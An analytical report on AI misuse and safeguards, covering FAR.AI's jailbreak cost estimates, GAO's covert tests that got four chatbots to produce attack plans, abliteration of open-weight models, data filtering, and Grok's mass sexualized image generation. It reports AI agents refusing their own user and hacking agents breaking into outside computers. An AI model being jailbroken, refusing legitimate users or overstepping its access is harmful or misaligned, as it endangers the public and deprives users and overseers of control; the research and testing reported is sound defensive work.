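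The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", which sounds more sinister than Anthropic's own account. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that nobody in these cases had said they wanted to build a weapon. The research itself may not reveal intent, because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Asking the scientists may not reveal it either. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

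David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that people should neither dismiss Anthropic's findings nor overreact to them, and that there is now clear evidence that some actors will try to misuse AI. This is true of the hackers and fraudsters in Anthropic's report, but the claim goes beyond what the company found about biology, because it could not establish what the scientists intended.

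### Materials, skill and testing

Sceptics can point to a long history of failed predictions. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, according to an article on the fears that followed in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, so even these five deaths probably required an expert with unusual access. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 1984 attack by amateurs, in which a cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants. Hundreds of people fell ill, but nobody died.

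An article in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel argues that many of the expected threats from AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

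Terrorists' known uses of AI fit this view. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to operate captured weapons, study failed attacks and improve its secrecy. This misuse is serious, but it was all for conventional fighting. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI developers should treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

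The practical objection is that information was never the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. An attacker has to get the materials without attracting attention, which a chatbot cannot do for them. They also need practical skill, and the Boston trial suggests that written advice is a poor substitute for it. Then they have to find out whether the weapon works. The rocket builders in Yemen could launch a rocket, see it fail and ask Claude why, but testing a pathogen is slower and could kill the person doing it. The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) adds that the complexity of a chemical or biological attack should give security services a chance to notice the planning.

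The usual reply is that AI can help with some of these obstacles. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, has warned that AI could speed up attackers by working out why their experiments failed. A textbook can't do that. A former Boko Haram commander described the same advantage in conventional fighting: "Trial and error can kill you." In the trial, participants with AI got further through the procedures, though they rarely finished, so people with more time might have succeeded.

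Would-be attackers aren't necessarily novices, either. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* accepts that terrorists have so far produced only crude weapons of low lethality, but argues that AI and advances in genetic engineering will probably change this, partly because many terrorists are well educated. It also finds the present warnings more credible than those before the Iraq war because they come from the leaders of AI companies rather than politicians. This argument is weak because those leaders know their models better than anyone but have no special knowledge of terrorists.

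The sceptics are more convincing about untrained individuals, because both laboratory and historical evidence support them. Their case is weaker for a group that already has a laboratory and a few competent biologists. Such a group has solved much of the problem of materials and skill, so expert advice could do more to help it overcome the rest. These groups are far rarer than malicious individuals without training, but a pathogen that spreads from person to person could do enormous harm even if only one attempt ever succeeded.

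### A forecast of the first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, applies this method to a future cyber, biological or chemical attack. It looks for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

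The computer scientist Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, explained the group's expectations in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The paper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Aum's subway attack, which injured thousands of people, would probably have qualified.

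Casper expects the first such attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected hosted one. He thinks the best safeguards for hosted models are very strong when a developer uses all of them, from monitoring users to removing dangerous research from the training data. If he is right, the most capable model in the world may be less dangerous than a slightly weaker one that answers all of an attacker's questions.

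He sees "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now", which is too vague to check. He is much surer about hacking, where the events of 2026 convinced him that the best models are already far better than people at finding flaws and at persistent attacks. For biological and chemical attacks, he says, there is less public research and there has been no major incident to learn from. He takes an attack in India, in which people consulted AI models about making poisons, as a sign that some capability exists, but he gives no evidence that the models' answers were useful.

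An attack counts as major if it causes $1 billion in damage, so the first one could be a hack that kills nobody. That hack would confirm the general warning, but it would not make a biological attack by novices any more likely.

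## How well model safeguards stop determined misusers

Stephen Casper's confidence in hosted models depends on developers combining several safeguards, because each one misses requests that another might catch. In 2026 tests, some companies did this far better than others.

### What a harmful request has to get past

The first safeguard is the model's own training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. This works well on people who ask openly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI and found that, without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of their requests about chemical weapons and explosives. But a model can rely on little besides the conversation, so it can misjudge people who lie about their purpose. The spies behind GTG-1002 got past Claude's training by posing as security testers.

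The second safeguard is a set of filters, or classifiers, which are separate programs that check the user's message before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it. They catch plainly harmful requests and familiar attacks, and an output filter can block dangerous instructions even after someone has fooled the model. But they can miss harmful text in an unfamiliar form, or a harmful purpose that only becomes clear over a whole conversation. Developers can add monitors that read the model's private reasoning or internal calculations, which may show signs of a dangerous answer even if the visible text looks harmless.

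Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. It can expose a campaign in which no single message looks suspicious, but by then the user may already have some of the answers. It also works poorly when attackers split their requests between companies.

Identity checks make it harder to come back after a ban, and they let a provider trust a known laboratory more than a stranger. They don't help much against a customer with a clean record, or against someone who uses a stolen account or buys access through a reseller.

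GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, sorts current practice into five measures. Two change the model, by filtering dangerous material out of its training data and by training it further afterwards. Two more, monitoring and access control, apply while people use the model. The fifth, testing before release, helps developers decide how to release a model and which safeguards it needs, but doesn't block any requests. Data filtering has an advantage over trained refusal because a user can't talk a model into revealing something it never learned. However, a capable model might still work out some of the missing information or look it up.

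### How FAR.AI put a price on resistance

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field and not just on one question. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

It assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half made the harmful aim obvious. A jailbreak counted as universal if it produced usable answers to at least 54 of the 72 requests in a field (75%).

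The team then collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. It tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. Among the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the tester's 500, the numbers were 385 and 231. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

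To turn these results into a cost, Timm and colleagues imagined an attacker who tries the random combinations one at a time. The attacker tests each on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise continues to a total of 103. That is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first one that passes. The cost is roughly:

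price of one attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

The calculation prices each attempt at what the company charges for the query. It raises the cost if the successful attacks are near copies of each other, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate weaknesses.

By this measure, finding a universal jailbreak in at least one field costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who needs one for a particular field would pay more:

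| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

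Where the random search found nothing, the team is 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. This minimum is the same in every such case, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other prices also differ from what a real criminal would pay. They could be too low because they are based on access to FAR.AI's tools and leave out the trouble of replacing banned accounts. They could be too high because they come from random search, whereas more than three quarters of the experienced tester's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one field. The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions.

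### Biology and cyber

In the table, even the two weaker models resisted every random attack in biology, though attacks on both succeeded in cyber for less than $600. Developers have put more work into preventing biological weapons and hacking than into other kinds of misuse, so effort alone doesn't explain the gap between biology and cyber. A developer can evidently improve safeguards in one field without improving them in the rest. The experienced tester found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better overall in the other four fields.

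Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The team used AI to judge the answers, and its verdicts matched human ones on 89% of 600 examples. The AI rarely mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one, but it missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of the successes for every attack, even an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be that evenly spread, since the team still found 10 biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Even so, the biology result is less reliable than it looks in the table.

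### Why the weakest provider matters most

Suppose a criminal wants help with hacking and doesn't care which company's model provides it. At FAR.AI's prices, the criminal would choose Grok 4.5 and pay $206, even if Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break. If SpaceXAI caught up with Anthropic, the criminal would switch to Gemini and pay $581. The price would rise above $14,200 only once Google had caught up too.

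This criminal therefore only has to jailbreak whichever of the four companies' models is easiest to jailbreak. When one model refused a request, CyberCartel's hackers switched to another.

The example assumes that the cheapest model is good enough for the job. If an attacker needs the most capable model, a company that protects its best model well still withholds help that weaker models can't give.

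Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard to improve protection at the companies with the weakest safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks in their collection can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They stress that a model can pass and still be insecure. But a model that fails lacks defences that other companies have already publicly described and use in their own products.

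The standard is modest enough that companies have little excuse for failing it. Meeting it may still take them a while, because the best-protected models in the test came from companies that had spent more than a year improving their layered defences. FAR.AI can't make anyone act on its results.

The clean results for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol have limits as well. The team tested only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to a model's replies, which take more resources but can work better against strong defences. It tested conversations, not agents that carry out tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about break-ins like those that hackers ran through Claude Code. It also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so it didn't measure uplift.

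### Four chatbots in a government test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, came closer to imitating one determined person. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). They asked two of the chatbots for help with a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid.

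All four chatbots' safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or removing information. The investigators got around them each time and had an attack plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO has not revealed which chatbot produced which plan.

The investigators checked the plans with experts, visited some of the proposed targets, and judged the plans largely viable. However, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one plan had the wrong date for the event it targeted, and that others included inaccurate maps or didn't account for physical barriers. To make the plans, the investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

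Account-level safeguards did little. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and IBTimes UK reports that the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports SpaceXAI's defence that it moderates accounts differently and that paid American accounts like GAO's carry less risk than free or foreign ones. Even if that is true on average, an attacker with an American payment card could look like a low-risk customer.

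One company reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. By its count, about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something safer. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that his team still got the information it wanted. If the company's count is right, answers that look harmless one by one may add up to a usable plan. The company may also have counted some harmful answers as harmless.

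Anthropic fairly objected that GAO had not measured uplift, because it had not compared the chatbots with other sources such as an ordinary internet search. GAO says that the information was not new but that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. But it also told Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, so the comparison with weeks or months is GAO's judgement rather than something it measured.

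GAO and FAR.AI tested Claude and ChatGPT differently, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. GAO used earlier versions, including Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). Its investigators needed only one workable plan from each chatbot and could change their approach as they went, while FAR.AI required an attack to work on three quarters of the requests in a field. OpenAI later tried the investigators' requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

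GAO ran one test per chatbot, so its results can't be used to rank the companies, and MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed. The tests do show that in spring 2026 a patient person could get past the safeguards of all four chatbots within a day.

### Legitimate users who get refused

Stricter safeguards also stop more people with good reasons to ask, such as Hugging Face's staff during the July 2026 attack, or a vaccine researcher whose question sets off one of Fable 5's biology filters. Even specialists find it hard to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Outside experts reviewed requests that FAR.AI had designed to have almost no innocent use, and they partly disagreed about the ones on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial and safety work. If experts with time to think can't agree on a request, a filter that has to decide immediately will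 block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones.

The leaderboard doesn't measure how often the models refuse legitimate questions. All 360 requests were harmful, so a model that refused to discuss chemistry would have got a perfect result in that field. A second score for legitimate questions would show whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved their results with few false refusals or many, and would keep companies from improving their ranking just by making their models refuse more. Restricted release could spare vetted researchers some of these false refusals.

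### A claimed trade-off with misalignment

A more unusual objection is that preventing misuse can itself cause misalignment. simeon_c made this argument in *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. To resist every sophisticated jailbreak attempt, the argument goes, a model has to become deeply suspicious of anything close to a forbidden subject, and training builds this suspicion into its values. An AI agent whose work touches on such a subject may then turn against its own user, even if the user has done nothing wrong.

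The argument starts from one incident in which AI agents in effect refused to obey simeon_c's co-founder. simeon_c calls this a direct consequence of the safeguards. The title alludes to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order.

The incident is weak evidence for that. An agent might disobey because of its safeguards, a misunderstanding of its instructions, or some unrelated part of its training. Telling these apart would require giving the same task to a similar model without the safeguards, and the essay includes no such comparison. A refusal could also be an ordinary false positive, which isn't evidence that the model has acquired aims of its own.

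simeon_c also points out that many recent incidents with AI agents have involved hacking or tests of hacking. This fits the theory, but there is a simpler explanation. Developers give agents hacking tools and difficult targets in these tests, so an agent that goes too far is more likely to do serious damage there than in a test of its writing.

The essay proposes experiments that could settle the matter. In one, researchers would give models tasks that come gradually closer to hacking and measure how often the models act against the user. simeon_c predicts a steep rise. Another would compare models that have different amounts of safety training, with and without filters. If training causes the problem and filters don't, developers could train their models less strictly and rely more on filters. But simeon_c suspects, with less confidence, that filters might do harm too, because a filter can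 shut down an agent mid-task.

A third proposal is less convincing. simeon_c wants OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks relied on hosted models, and to remove the anti-hacking safeguards trained into their models if the share is above half. The estimate would count the attacks that succeeded but not those the safeguards prevented. A high share could mean that the safeguards are useless, or that most attackers prefer hosted models and many more would succeed if the safeguards were removed.

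Even before any of these experiments are run, simeon_c leans towards removing most safeguards against hacking while keeping the filters for biology. simeon_c accepts that this would help unskilled attackers, but expects defenders to gain more. FAR.AI's results give some reason to doubt that such a drastic step is necessary, since two companies' models resisted all of its attacks on their cyber safeguards. The proposed experiments would have to test whether those models also behave worse towards their users.

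## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer filter or monitor what people do with their own copies, or cut off their access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes this loss of control as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can correct the next version but not the copies people already have.

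Owners of a copy can also remove its safeguards, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning can consistently undo the safeguards developers add after the main training, within several hundred training steps or fewer. Research cited in the paper suggests this is because safeguard training tends to leave a model's knowledge intact and only adds a thin layer of new behaviour. A company can even weaken the safeguards by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents.

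Attackers may not need to go to this trouble. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model helped with attacks without refusing, The Decoder reports.

### How far open models trail closed ones

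The danger also depends on how capable the downloadable models are. AISI gave two of them 70 short hacking tasks. One of them, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI based its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag on these two results, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025.

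The long tests are more like real attacks, but AISI has few of them and treats the result as weaker evidence. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the intruder. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of a closed model from February 2026, although its general abilities were closer to those of one from December 2025.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on an index of general ability that combines many tests. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, took the best open model on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. This method favours open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings. If the open model must have the higher estimated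 score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives a separate figure for hacking from October 2026.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
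| Epoch AI | General | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. The true gap in general ability may be larger than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

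### How much time a restricted release gives defenders

If a developer gives a new model only to vetted defenders, they have until an open model catches up to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. The time they can spend looking for flaws is roughly:

lag − wait for access − time to write and install the fixes

Suppose defenders wait one month for access and need two months to get fixes onto people's computers. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, they have one to four months to find the flaws. An organisation that gets access three months late may have no time left.

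Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November. But AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made that spring. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Defenders may therefore have more time before open models match a jump like that, though it would be rash to plan on it.

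Early access can be very useful. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months. These figures don't account for how serious the bugs were.

A software fix protects only the people who have installed it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test using Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and a victim only had to click once. An essay on the programming blog jyn.dev argues that AI can now find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that deploying the repairs is the hard part. Epoch AI's result supports this, at least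 for Firefox, and it means an open model can be dangerous even if it is too weak to find new flaws by itself.

The developer of an open model can give defenders more time by delaying the release of its parameters. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the parameters while it completed safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

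### What criminals are looking for

The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, but gives no figure. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily the models complied with requests. Some members removed the models' safety behaviour themselves, a technique called abliteration.

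However, jailbreaking was still the biggest topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. *Dark AI*, a separate analysis of more than 7,400 posts about AI by the security company BI.ZONE, found that over 77% were about getting around the restrictions on public models. Some of those models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, are also available to download, so the figure doesn't cleanly separate hosted models from open ones. Both studies count what people write about, not what they use in attacks. They support the claim that interest in open models is growing, but not that most criminals have switched to them.

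Other criminals steal access to hosted models. A program uses an access key to connect to a model, and the provider bills the key's owner. One seller in Bitsight's study offered a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, in which buyers enter stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, set a budget and supply a list of targets. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 computers. Help Net Security writes that the tool gets around the providers' safety training, but it doesn't explain how the tool does this. A stolen key by itself hides the attacker's identity and leaves the owner with the bill, but the provider still runs the model and can cancel the key.

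A stolen key is therefore more useful to someone who wants the most capable model, while an open model suits someone who doesn't want to be watched. Both still require some skill. Sophos, another security company, found forum members asking each other for help with AI services, sometimes with basic setup.

### Filtering the training data

People who download an open-weight model can remove safeguards that its developers added late in development, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models from the start. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, expects the first major AI-enabled attack to involve an open or poorly protected model.

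The team trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list that an AI model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was over 90% of them.
2. A small AI classifier read the flagged documents and removed those that seemed to contain dangerous knowledge.

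The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The full filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

The researchers then tested the models on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models scored about as well as they would have by guessing. They showed no overall loss of ability in other subjects.

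The team tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled the strongest of the older safeguards.

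Filtering did not stop models from using the missing information when the team gave them a passage containing it. Another safeguard, circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, helped against this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that has to look things up gives an attacker little, since the attacker could run the same search. This argument is less convincing for a model that can also explain what it finds and apply it to a failed experiment.

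The experiment is good evidence that filtering is harder to undo than refusal training. It is weaker evidence about real weapons, because the models were far less capable than current ones and the test measured factual knowledge, not help with laboratory work. The longest attack also took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a determined group could use much more computing power.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher who downloads a filtered model gets the same knowledge gaps as everyone else. The provider of a hosted model could give trusted users a separate database with the missing knowledge.

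Later work gives reasons to doubt that filtering would do much against hacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that many attacks don't depend on memorised examples, because a model that can write code and reason about software can work out an attack for itself, and an agent can look up whatever it lacks. The paper doesn't report a filtering experiment, but GLM-5.3 fits its argument. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from training after the main stage, and called the new hacking abilities "emergent". This isn't a direct test, because GLM-5.2 could already hack well. Still, a developer can't remove programming from the training data of a model it sells to programmers. Filtering looks more promising for biology, where the dangerous material is a smaller and more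 separate part of what a model learns.

### The case for publishing weights

Open models have some well-established benefits. AISI warns about their misuse but also uses them, because some safety research requires access to the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study what filtering does. Organisations can run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and they can rely on it because the developer can't change or withdraw it, which is also what makes misuse hard to stop.

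Open models also compete with closed ones. On tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek at the developer's advertised price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Low prices help attackers as well as small firms and researchers.

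The argument that open models help defenders has less evidence behind it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, during the July 2026 attack, and the company's head, Clément Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Neither Delangue nor Papadatos has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more. Hugging Face's experience shows that an open model can help when closed ones refuse, while Mozilla's shows that defenders can also gain a great deal from a closed model if its developer gives them access.

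That dependence on the developer's choice is the basis of the political argument for openness. No company or government can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But this protects users whatever they do with the model. In Mali, the intelligence service's surveillance platform could outlast Anthropic's ban because it ran on a local model. Openness also doesn't give outsiders the same power as the leading companies, whose best models remain closed and several months ahead of open ones. How much openness limits concentration of power in practice is still largely unsettled.

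The reply that publication is irreversible has much better support, since researchers have repeatedly removed safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. But irreversibility also weakens the case for restricting later models with the same abilities. Zhuo and colleagues point out that once a capability has spread, limits on any one model do little to prevent misuse. The most important release is therefore the first to make a dangerous capability available to download. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't appear to cover open ones so far.

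## Harm caused by careless developers

Hosting a model protects people only if the provider uses the control that hosting gives it. At the end of 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered an image editor with weak safeguards, then took two weeks to block the most common abuse on its social network. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tested hacking agents without keeping track of what those agents could reach, and the agents broke into other organisations' computers.

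### What Grok did to people's photos

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results where anyone could see them. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

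Some of the women were actresses or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary X users. The news site Indicator reports that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had just killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor.

There are two main estimates of the scale. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues used AI models to examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. It applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days and estimated a total of about 3 million, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated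 3 million sexualized images*.

The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to an estimated total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the total as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, since 23,000 is a central estimate and the Center did not establish that each image was illegal.

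Neither estimate measures consent. The Center counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. But there is little doubt about the overall scale. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of over 20,000 images, found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

Tools for making fake nudes already existed, but Grok made the abuse free and easy and gave the results an audience. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok produced more than 43,000 sexualised images on an average day.

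### Two weeks to a partial fix

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" that it was "urgently fixing", but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its developer is doing. X imposed the first real limit on 8 January, when it restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell a lot, but Futurism (2026) noted that paying users could still digitally undress strangers in images.

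On 14 January, two weeks after the surge began, X blocked all users from getting Grok's account to edit real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing. It also promised to stop Grok on X from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Storey points out in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that users might get around a country-level block with a VPN, which disguises their location. Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

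These limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private a week later. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child sexual abuse online, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

The risk was foreseeable. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's first three reports named Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post article, based on internal documents, which reported that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

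Neglect explains the release better than it explains X's conduct over the next two weeks. By early January the abuse was publicly visible and governments were complaining, yet X kept the feature running for anyone who paid. X said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, but its conduct was closer to what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference.

### Investigations without a verdict

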